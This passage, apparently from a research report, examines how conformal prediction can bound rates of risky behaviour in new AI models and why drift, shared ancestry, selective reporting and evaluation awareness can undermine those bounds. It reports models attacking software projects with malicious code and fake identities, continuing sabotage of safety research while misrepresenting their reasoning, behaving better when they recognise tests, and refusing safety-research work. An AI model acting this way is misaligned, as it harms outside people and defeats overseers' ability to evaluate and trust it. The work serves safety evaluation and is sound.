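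Coverage also applies to one behaviour at a time. A developer that sets separate 95% bounds for 20 behaviours, the number that Williams and colleagues tracked, should expect up to one bound to fail, on average, for each new model. Raising each bound to 99.75% would keep the chance of any failure to 5%, but would need 399 calibration models. The developer could instead apply the method to each calibration model's largest error across the 20 behaviours. Nineteen models are then enough for a 95% guarantee on all 20 behaviours together, although the hardest behaviour to predict will usually determine the width of every bound.

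### Why more prompts cannot replace more models

A developer with nineteen calibration models and 5,000 prompts for each has 95,000 answers, but cannot use each answer as a calibration point. The proof requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable. Answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble answers from a new model, so the 95,000 answers and one from the new model would not be exchangeable.

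Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) extended conformal prediction to grouped data of this kind in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. They assume that the groups are independent draws from one population and that the observations within each group are independent draws from that group's distribution. For AI models, a group is one model, and an observation might be its failure rate on one randomly chosen topic.

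Their simplest method with a guarantee picks one observation at random from each group and discards the rest. The chosen observations are exchangeable with one from a new group, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. Dunn and colleagues show that the method needs more than 1/α − 1 groups to produce a useful interval, but only one observation from each. Their rule keeps borderline values, so 95% coverage takes 20 groups instead of 19. The method's weakness is that the interval depends on which observations are chosen. On one simulated data set with 100 groups of 100 observations, the lower end of a 90% interval varied between −3.6 and −1.7.

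Lee and colleagues proposed hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses every observation. It gives each of the *K* calibration groups a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), divided equally among the group's observations. The remaining 1/(*K* + 1) represents the new group and is placed at an infinite error, because that group's errors are unobserved. The bound is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

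Adding prompts divides each group's weight into smaller pieces but doesn't reduce the weight at infinity. The bound is finite only if 1/(*K* + 1) is at most α, so 95% coverage still requires at least 19 models, however many prompts each has answered. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and an 80% target, hierarchical conformal prediction covered 85.5% of new observations, while an earlier method without the weight at infinity covered 76.6%, which is below the target.

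If the developer wants to bound the new model's overall rate, each earlier model contributes only one error, so the hierarchical method reduces to the split version. More prompts then help only by making the measured rates more accurate. Suppose the predictor's errors would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale if every rate were known exactly. At a true rate of 0.1%, 5,000 prompts produce about five failures per model, and random variation in that count raises the standard deviation to about 0.36. With 50,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.31.

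### Using a few observations from the new model

A developer usually has some test results for the new model before release. Hierarchical conformal prediction can't use them, because it predicts the first observation from a new group. Adding these results to the calibration data could break the symmetry between groups, since the new model typically has far fewer results than the earlier models.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a solution. If the new group has *m* observations, the method selects the earlier groups with more than *m*, picks one of them at random, and removes it from the calibration set. It then treats the new group as if it were the same size as the removed group, with only the first *m* observations seen. It uses half of these *m* observations to adjust the predictor to the new group, and makes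 the same adjustment in every calibration group. The errors on the other half go into the calibration set. Only the unseen part of the new group still has its weight at infinity.

One of their simulations has 20 earlier groups with 21 observations each. Ten groups are used to fit the predictor, and the ten left for calibration are too few, so the original hierarchical method gives an infinite interval at the 95% level. The new method gives the new group a weight of one tenth. After 14 observations from that group, seven have adjusted the predictor, seven count as calibration errors and seven remain unseen. The unseen seven put half of the group's weight, or 5%, at infinity, which is just low enough for a finite 95% interval.

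Even when both methods give finite intervals, the new method's can be much narrower. In a simulation with 20 observations from the new group, its 90% intervals were 60% narrower than the original method's. For incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California, they were 67% narrower and still covered 93.8% of the outcomes. Much of the gain comes from adjusting the predictor to the new group. Without that step, the average width of the 90% intervals in the simulation was 26.7 instead of 13.6.

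Two of the method's assumptions could easily fail in safety testing. The number of observations in a group must be unrelated to how the group behaves, but developers may test a model more heavily because it worries them. Mallick and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations need not have a large effect, although the formal guarantee no longer applies. The observations must also come from the same distribution as the outcome to be predicted, so the method cannot by itself connect results on test prompts to behaviour in real use. The interval is also for the next observation, such as the failure rate on one more topic, rather than for the model's overall failure rate.

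### Intervals that assume a statistical model

Another approach is to assume a probability distribution for everything that is uncertain and calculate the interval from it. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, do this for benchmark scores. Each AI model has a vector of skills,

θ = *u* + *Bx*,

where *x* contains the logarithms of the model's size and amount of training data, together with their product. The matrix *B* says how each skill grows with these quantities and is the same for every model. The vector *u* belongs to the model family and follows a normal distribution across families. The expected score on a benchmark is

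γ + (1 − γ)σ(λ · θ + *b*),

where γ is the score from guessing, σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, λ says how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and *b* sets how easy it is. Actual scores vary around this value according to a beta distribution.

To predict a model's score, the method draws a plausible set of parameters, then a value of *u* that fits the family's known results, and finally a score from the beta distribution. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval. Cai and colleagues fitted four skills to 12 benchmarks, using data on 285 models from 170 families. They then used results for smaller models to predict the scores of held-out models in the same families, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for two difficult reasoning benchmarks,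 GPQA and MuSR, were wide. They were wide mainly because individual scores scatter, so better parameter estimates would narrow them only slightly.

The test was favourable because every held-out model had smaller relatives in the data. For a new family, *u* could take any value that the assumed normal distribution allows. Cai and colleagues also treat a fine-tuned model as a different family from its base model, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict across families. Developers shape refusals and other safety behaviour largely through fine-tuning, so intervals for misbehaviour may depend more on *u* than intervals for capability do, but the study covers only benchmark scores.

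If its assumptions are correct, a statistical model can do things that conformal prediction cannot. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval from linear regression has exact coverage at each value of the traits when the relationship is linear and the errors are normal with constant variance. Nor does it require at least 19 or 999 models, as conformal prediction does. The table uses a simple normal model of the nineteen calibration errors, assuming a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

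| Coverage level | Calibration models needed for a finite conformal bound | Conformal bound from 19 models | Bound assuming normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| 99% | 99 | 100% | 0.61% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 100% | 1.3% |

The two methods nearly agree at 90% and 95%, where there are observed errors to rely on. The normal model's bounds at 99% and 99.9% lie beyond the largest observed error, so they depend on the assumed shape of the tail. If the standard deviation is known to be 0.3, the 95% bound is 0.31% with normal errors and 0.26% with a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values. At 99.9%, the bounds are 0.85% and 5.9%. Nineteen errors are too few to tell reliably which shape is right.

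## Why a new model may not be exchangeable with earlier ones

The coverage of a conformal bound depends on the new model being exchangeable with earlier ones. This is doubtful because developers change their data, methods and products with each release, build new models from old ones, and choose which results to publish. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Only the prediction errors need to be exchangeable. If rates of risky behaviour halve every year and the predictor accounts for this, the errors may show no trend even though the rates do. A change between models can break exchangeability when the predictor doesn't account for it.

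### Steady change across releases

Suppose the errors in the nineteen-model example have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale, and their average rises by 0.02 with each release. Each model then typically misbehaves about 5% more, relative to its prediction, than the one before. These small increases add up by the twentieth model. If the errors are normally distributed, the new model's error has about a 13% chance of exceeding all nineteen earlier ones, so the 95% bound covers it only about 87% of the time.

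A developer can look for drift by plotting the errors in release order. If the errors are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so a permutation test can compare the observed trend with the trends in reshuffled data. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studies such tests for a single regression coefficient, which could be the effect of release order after adjusting for the models' traits. When the errors are exchangeable, one of these tests has a false-alarm rate of at most twice its nominal level. Missed drift is a larger problem than false alarms, because in the example above an ordinary one-sided regression test at the 5% level detects the trend only about 45% of the time. A non-significant result from nineteen models is therefore weak evidence against drift.

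Real trends can also change direction. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, with two to five runs of each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the explanation it usually gave in its reasoning.

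| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
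| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's rate rose steeply and then fell almost to zero in the three models released after Mythos 5. OpenAI's rate rose with each model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes attacks in which the model used fake identities to deceive software developers.

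Nobody could have forecast these numbers well from the trend alone. A straight line through the first two OpenAI models' rates predicts 14% for GPT-6 Astra, while a straight line on the logit scale, with half a failure added to each count, predicts about 85%. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back are more informative than either line. They were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable successor can overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the increases.

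### Shared ancestry

Models from one developer often share training data, code and safety policies, and a developer may build one model from another. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can create similar ties between models from different companies, so grouping models by developer may miss some of these ties.

Ancestry reduces the amount of independent evidence. Suppose the errors of any two models from the same developer have correlation ρ, and the errors of models from different developers are independent. The average error of *m* models from one developer has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*, where σ² is the variance of a single error. With *n* models in total and *m* from each developer, the overall average is therefore as precise as the average of

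*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent models. This number is the effective sample size. For 20 models from four developers, five from each, with a correlation of 0.8, it is 20/4.2, or about 4.8.

More models from the same four developers could never raise the effective sample size above 4/0.8 = 5. One model from a fifth developer would add about 1, if the analyst weights the developers appropriately.

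A conformal bound that treats the 20 models as exchangeable with the new one does not account for any of this. If the new model comes from a fifth developer and the errors are normally distributed, its error exceeds all 20 earlier ones about 11% of the time, compared with 4.8% (1 in 21) under exchangeability. If models from the same developer had identical errors, the figure would be 20%, because the 20 models would supply only four distinct values.

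If the new model instead comes from one of the four developers, average coverage stays close to the target, but the bound doesn't account for that developer's record. If the developer's last five models all misbehaved more than predicted, the sixth probably will too, and a bound that weights all 20 models equally is likely to be too low.

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which they read a record of harmful past actions and chose what to do next. Under neutral instructions, the three Anthropic models never chose an unsafe action. The two DeepSeek models chose one in 37% and 48% of scenarios, and the two Google models in 41% and 76%. A standard analysis of variance on all 17 rates gives a within-developer correlation of about 0.7. With that correlation, the 17 models provide about as much information as six independent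 ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from only five developers, and the rates for OpenAI's seven models alone ranged from 0% to 40%.

A developer can test whether a predictor depends on shared ancestry among models by refitting it without any of one company's models and then predicting the results for those models. If the errors are clearly larger than when the same number of randomly chosen models is left out, the predictor's accuracy has depended on having related models in the data used to fit it.

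### Selective testing and reporting

The earlier models available for comparison are those whose results somebody chose to produce and publish. Suppose a company has tested 20 models and publishes the errors of all but the worst one. An analyst who assumes these 19 are the full set uses their largest error as a 95% bound on the new model's error. If all 20 models and the new one are exchangeable, the new model exceeds that bound with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% that the bound implies. If the company has tested 30 models and withholds the worst 11, the probability is 12/31, or 39%.

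Selection can make predictions less reliable even when nobody intends to mislead. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) simulated an election night in which some US counties report earlier than others. They fitted a predictor to 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and used it to predict the change in the Democratic vote from 2016 to 2020 in the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the actual change in only 74% of those counties.

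Safety evaluators also leave models out for good reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The main comparison therefore lacks the OpenAI model with the highest attack rate in the other experiment. An analyst who built a population of earlier models from the replay results would be missing one for a reason connected with the behaviour to be predicted.

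Counts of real incidents depend on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The company later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. If a company searches its newest model's records more thoroughly than its older models' records, the newest will look worse even if it behaves the same.

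Readers can seldom detect this kind of selection from published numbers. The best protection is a complete list of the models tested, written before anyone sees the results. Without one, an analyst can at least ask whether the models missing from a test have something in common.

### New training methods and tools

A new training method or new tools can change a model's behaviour abruptly. If the change first appears in the new model, the calibration errors don't reflect it, because they come from earlier models. The models' measured traits may not reveal it either, in which case exchangeability fails because of a conditional shift, a change in how safety relates to those traits.

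*History Anchors* describes models that look the same on one measurement and behave very differently on another. In each scenario, the model reads about three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it, and then chooses from two safe and two unsafe next steps. Rodríguez Salgado ran every scenario twice, the second time adding one sentence to the system prompt that told the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history.

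| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |

All six models scored 0% under the neutral prompt, so no one could have used that score to predict which would change. A developer who had tested both prompts only on the smaller models would have expected the larger models' scores to rise modestly, and would have been badly wrong.

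In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey responses, nine of the 17 models made the misconduct worse by choosing to backdate a document so that the exclusions looked planned.

Rodríguez Salgado checked two simpler explanations. With the same added sentence but a harmless history, no model chose unsafe actions more than 8% of the time, so the sentence alone was not responsible. Changing the order of the options left the effect largely intact. The number of harmful actions needed in the history differed between models. One out of three raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's rate stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two.

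In the Anthropic family and OpenAI's GPT-5 line, the most capable models generally shifted most, although Sonnet 4.6 shifted slightly more than the larger Opus 4.7. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the skill that helps a model follow a long task also makes it better at continuing a bad one. The Google and DeepSeek models started with high unsafe rates, which left less room for an increase. The scenarios were short and hand-written, each model answered each scenario once, and reasoning was off wherever the provider allowed it. The exact percentages may not carry over to real agents, but the result shows that models with equal scores on one test can behave differently under slightly different instructions.

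A model with tools can do things that earlier chat models had no opportunity to do. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated tasks and judged 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. In one task, an agent looked up the records for a building permit, saw that a fire inspection was still pending, and finalised the permit anyway. The harm was in the tool call, so earlier models' chat answers would contain nothing comparable. The study also ran each task with two versions of the instructions. The version that warned the agent about safety risks and the limits of its authority lowered the unsafe rate for most types of risk. Rewriting the system prompt for a new release can therefore also break exchangeability.

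Long tasks can also weaken the connection between a model's answers and its actions. In the replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work given to the model to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

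All the models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 (six of seven) often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not know enough about its training to confirm this. If they are right, a predictor that uses a model's answers to questions as a trait could work for chat models but fail for agents.

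A sudden change of this kind causes a visible jump in prediction errors only once the developer has measured some models affected by it. Until then, the developer has to check what changed in training, tools and instructions, and test the new model under those conditions.

### Training against the measured behaviour

Developers use safety tests to find problems and then train the next model to avoid them. That may make the model safer, but it can also change how test results relate to behaviour in real use.

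Suppose earlier models failed on 1% of test prompts and 0.2% of comparable requests in real use, a ratio of five to one. The developer trains the next model on prompts resembling the test, and both failure rates fall to 0.1%. Applying the old ratio to the new test result would predict a rate of 0.02% in real use, one fifth of the actual rate. Training cut the test rate tenfold but only halved the rate in real use, so the model is safer than its predecessors by much less than the test results suggest.

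A behaviour measured in earlier models can change greatly in newer ones. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help. The institute later tested four newer Anthropic models, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals in the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A forecast of their refusal rates based on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 would have been far too high.

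Anthropic may have trained its models not to refuse this work, or refusals may have fallen as a side effect of other changes. The institute also improved and expanded its test scenarios between rounds, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

Other behaviours did not consistently improve as refusals fell. In a second test, UK AISI gave each model a task history in which another model had begun to sabotage the research. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage in 3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Mythos Preview in 7% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the two 4.6 models. Mythos Preview had nearly stopped refusing but was the most likely of the four to continue sabotage, so a developer should not expect a fall in one measured behaviour to come with a similar fall in the others.

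Evaluators can check whether a model was trained against a test by writing new prompts for the same behaviour and keeping them private. If a new model does much better than its predecessors on the old prompts but only slightly better on the new ones, its score on the old prompts is a poor basis for prediction.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, misbehaves at rate *v* in those runs and at rate *u* in the rest. The measured rate is

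(1 − *a*)*u* + *av*.

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, *v* is zero and the measured rate is (1 − *a*)*u*. Suppose *u* is 10% for both an old model and a new one. If the old model recognises the test in 2% of runs and the new one in 90%, the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 1%. The rate in real use is 10% for both, because there is no test to recognise.

The low attack rates of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer models, which attacked far less, recognised the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall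 in attacks to better alignment.

The formula gives the level of awareness needed to explain the whole fall. Suppose Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5, roughly 60% of the time, when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did. To have a measured rate of 1%, it would then need to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. Mythos 5.1, with a measured rate of 0.3%, would need to do so in 99.5%. Models seem unlikely to recognise tests that reliably, so some of the improvement may well be real, but written reasoning is not enough to confirm this because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Awareness could also explain only part of the fall. Opus 5 would also have a measured rate of 1% if it recognised the test in 90% of runs and attacked in 10% of the rest.

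The replay of the incident is another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked in the 100 new exercises, but in the replay, which began with an attack already under way, they often continued it. Anthropic also tested both models in a simulation of one of its own incidents, where they took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 but still at rates the company called concerning.

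A model that believes everything around it is simulated can distort a test in the opposite direction. It may attack because it thinks nobody will be hurt, which makes the measured rate higher than the rate in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% could therefore be too high an estimate for the real internet. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, and Mythos 5 had made the same kind of mistake in July, when it treated a real person as part of the exercise. For these reasons, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

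Whether a model recognises a test depends on the test as well as the model. UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in the standard version of the same software. If a developer tests a new model in a more realistic setting than it used for earlier models, the new model may misbehave more often because of the setting. If the developer keeps the old setting, the new model may misbehave less often only because it is better at recognising the test.

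A developer can test each model at several levels of realism and check whether it misbehaves more often as it recognises fewer of the scenarios as tests. Comparing runs with and without this recognition within a single test is less reliable, because the scenarios that look artificial may also differ in other ways. The most direct check is the rate of misbehaviour in real use, but a developer cannot measure this for the new model before release.

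### How much coverage a violation can cost

Barber and colleagues derived a limit on how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the data are not exchangeable. Their method lets the analyst give each earlier model a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The new model has weight 1, placed at an infinite error as in hierarchical conformal prediction. Dividing by the total gives each earlier model the share

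*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/(1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

The analyst then finds the bound from the accumulated shares as before. Equal weights of 1 give back the ordinary method. The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (*s*₁*d*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ measures how much it would matter if earlier model *i* and the new model swapped places. More precisely, it is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the errors before and after the swap, which is the largest amount by which the swap could change the probability of any event. If the data are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and nothing is lost, whatever the weights.

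Suppose that *d*ᵢ is 0.02 for the most recent of nineteen models, 0.04 for the one before it, and so on up to 0.38 for the oldest. With equal weights, each model has a weight of 1/20. The distances add up to 0.02 × 190 = 3.8, so the guaranteed coverage falls by 3.8/20, or 19 percentage points. A bound with a stated coverage of 95% is guaranteed only 76% coverage.

The developer could weight recent models more heavily, giving the latest 0.9, the one before it 0.9², and so on. These weights add up to 7.78, and the loss falls to about 12.5 percentage points. But the new model's share of the total weight, which is placed at an infinite error, rises to 1/8.78, or 11.4%. No finite bound can then have a stated coverage above 88.6%, and subtracting the loss leaves about 76% again. The developer would do better using only the nine latest models, with equal weights.

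| Weights | Highest stated coverage with a finite bound | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all nineteen models | 95.0% | 19.0 points | 76.0% |
| 0.9 to the power of age | 88.6% | 12.5 points | 76.2% |
| 1 for the nine latest, 0 for the rest | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 81.0% |

For this pattern of drift, no choice of weights can guarantee more than 81% coverage with a finite bound. Including old models adds more drift, and discarding them leaves too few errors to support a higher guarantee. Weights can also be based on how closely each model's traits match those of the new model, but such weights address a different problem, covariate shift, and rest on other assumptions.

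The result also depends on 0.02 being the effect of swapping two models. If it were instead the distance between the two models' individual distributions, *d*ᵢ could be almost twice as large. For independent models, a distance *t* between their distributions allows a swap distance of up to 2*t* − *t*². The possible loss with equal weights would then be about 33 points.

Coverage often falls by less than the bound allows, and a shift can even raise it, for example if errors become less variable over time. In simulated data with gradual drift and a 90% target, Barber and colleagues found that the ordinary method covered 83.8% of outcomes and a weighted version covered 88.8%. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, the figures were 85.2% and 89.0%, and the weighted intervals were about 7% wider. These data sets had thousands of points, so the researchers could reduce the weight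 by just 1% per step back in time and still have plenty of recent data, which a developer with nineteen models could not do.

The developer also has to assume values for the distances, since nineteen errors are too few to estimate them. Assumed values may be tolerable for slow drift, but an abrupt change is much harder to handle. If a new training method arrived three releases ago and made all older models irrelevant, weights of 0.9 to the power of age would leave 61% of the total weight on those older models, and coverage could fall by up to 61 percentage points. If the new model is the first to use the method, every distance may be close to 1, and the formula then gives no useful guarantee of coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that no other method could guarantee coverage in that situation without further assumptions.

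## Reweighting earlier models to match the new one

Recency weights don't use what the developer already knows about the new model, such as its capability score. The developer can instead weight earlier models by traits it can measure, giving the most weight to those most similar to the next generation. If new models differ from earlier ones only in those traits, this fully restores the stated coverage, although sometimes only by making the bound infinite.

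### Covariate shift as a claim about AI models

For AI models, the covariate-shift assumption is that earlier and new models with the same measured traits have the same distribution of rates of risky behaviour. Individual models with those traits can still have different rates. For example, earlier models with a capability score of 1 might have rates from 0.02% to 0.5%, as long as new models with that score would have the same distribution of rates.

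A developer cannot check this assumption for the new generation before release. In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) treat covariate shift as a missing-data problem in which the new group's outcomes are missing. The assumption is then that no unmeasured factor is related to both the group and the outcome. They note that this cannot be tested without some additional condition.

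Past generations allow a partial check. Suppose the developer has ten models from each of two earlier generations, with similar traits, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale. If the later generation misbehaved twice as often at the same traits, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 70% of the time. Finding no difference would be mildly reassuring about that earlier transition, but the next transition might involve a new training method.

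### Deriving the weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended conformal prediction to this setting. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of traits among earlier models and *q*(*x*) the density in the new generation. Let *f*(*y*|*x*) be the density of the risky behaviour rate for given traits, and suppose it is the same for both groups. All models are independent draws.

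Suppose someone sees the traits and rates of all *n* + 1 models without knowing which one is new. The probability that it is model *i* is proportional to *q*(*x*ᵢ)*f*(*y*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ), multiplied by *p*(*x*ⱼ)*f*(*y*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ) for every other model *j*. Dividing by the product of *p*(*x*)*f*(*y*|*x*) over all *n* + 1 models, which is the same whichever one is new, leaves only the density ratio

*w*(*x*ᵢ) = *q*(*x*ᵢ)/*p*(*x*ᵢ).

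The probability that model *i* is the new one is therefore

*w*(*x*ᵢ)/(*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ₊₁)).

If the two generations have the same traits, every *w* is 1 and the probability is 1/(*n* + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, the method weights each calibration error by its model's probability. It places the new model's probability at infinity, as the earlier weighted methods do, so the bound is finite only if that probability is at most α.

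Reweighting gives the new model a weight that depends on its traits and can be much larger than any earlier model's, whereas recency weighting always gives it a weight of 1.

### The nineteen models again

In the nineteen-model example, the calibration models' capability scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the next generation's scores are normal with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

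*w*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 2)²/2)/exp(−*x*²/2) = exp(2*x* − 2).

The most capable calibration model, at 1.645, has a weight of 3.6, and the least capable, at −1.645, has a weight of 0.005. The nineteen weights add up to about 9.3. The most capable model accounts for 39% of that total, and the ten least capable together account for less than 6%.

Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard rule of thumb for how much information remains, the effective sample size

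(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)²/(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²).

The effective sample size for these weights is about 4.7, so the nineteen models provide roughly as much information as five equally weighted ones. The coverage they can support depends on where the new model falls.

| New model's capability score | Its weight | Share placed at infinity | Highest coverage with a finite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
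| 1 | 1.0 | 9.7% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| 2.5 | 20.1 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 54.6 | 85.4% | 14.6% |

At a score of 1, a finite bound with 90% coverage is barely possible. The predicted rate in the example was 0.1%, and the two largest calibration errors were +0.6 and +0.4. Without weights, the 90% bound used the second-largest error and came to 0.25%. With these weights, the developer can disregard the largest error only if it came from one of the four least capable models, whose records get almost no weight. Otherwise the bound rises to 0.4%.

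At a score of 2.5, no finite bound can have more than about 32% coverage, which is too low to be useful for a release decision. An infinite bound at 90% or 95% is the right result, since none of the nineteen models comes close to that score. Ordinary conformal prediction would still have given a 95% bound of 0.4%, without any sign that the new model was unusual.

Adding a single strong model has limited benefit, because most of the calibration weight falls on that model. If the top calibration model had scored 2.5 instead of 1.645, the highest possible coverage for a new model at 2.5 would rise from 32% to 56%. But that one model would have 78% of the calibration weight, and the effective sample size would fall to 1.6.

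The stated coverage is also an average over the whole new generation. With these nineteen models, a finite 95% bound exists only for the roughly 9% of new models that score below about 0.64. The rest get an infinite bound, which can never fail, so the finite bounds could fail much more than 5% of the time without violating the guarantee.

### Estimating the density ratio

The example assumes that the developer knows the distribution of the next generation's traits. In practice the developer has to estimate it. Tibshirani and colleagues show how to do this with a classifier. The developer labels the earlier data points 0 and the new ones 1, then trains the classifier to estimate the probability *p̂*(*x*) that a point with traits *x* is new. The estimated weight is *p̂*(*x*)/(1 − *p̂*(*x*)), so a point with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. Any constant factor in the weights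 cancels in the shares.

This worked well in their test, which predicted the noise made by NASA airfoils from five measurements such as frequency and angle of attack. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of outcomes in a deliberately shifted population. Weighting with the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. However, each split had about 380 calibration points and nearly 190 points from the shifted population.

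A developer may have only one or a few models from the new generation. If the only new model is more capable than every earlier one, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. Logistic regression, a standard choice of classifier, then has no finite solution. Assuming the new generation follows a bell curve avoids this problem, but the curve's centre and width must still be estimated, and one model provides no information about the width. It is also unclear what distribution "the new generation" refers to, since a company doesn't choose its next model by drawing from one.

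A developer who underestimates the jump will overestimate the coverage that a finite bound can have. For example, if they assume that the next generation's mean is 1 when it is really 2, they will calculate that a finite bound for a new model at 2 can have up to 79% coverage, when the correct limit is 56%.

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) describes a limit on how much coverage can fall because of errors in the estimated weights, which it credits to earlier work by Lei and Candès. Estimated weights imply a distribution for the new generation, and coverage holds for that distribution. Coverage for the true distribution can be lower by at most the total variation distance between the two. The table applies this limit to the example, assuming that the developer knows the curve is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates only its mean, using other models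 from the new generation.

| New-generation models used for the estimate | Typical error in the mean | Possible loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 38 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20 points |
| 16 | 0.25 | 10 points |
| 64 | 0.125 | 5 points |

Few developers will have even 16 models from a generation they haven't released yet.

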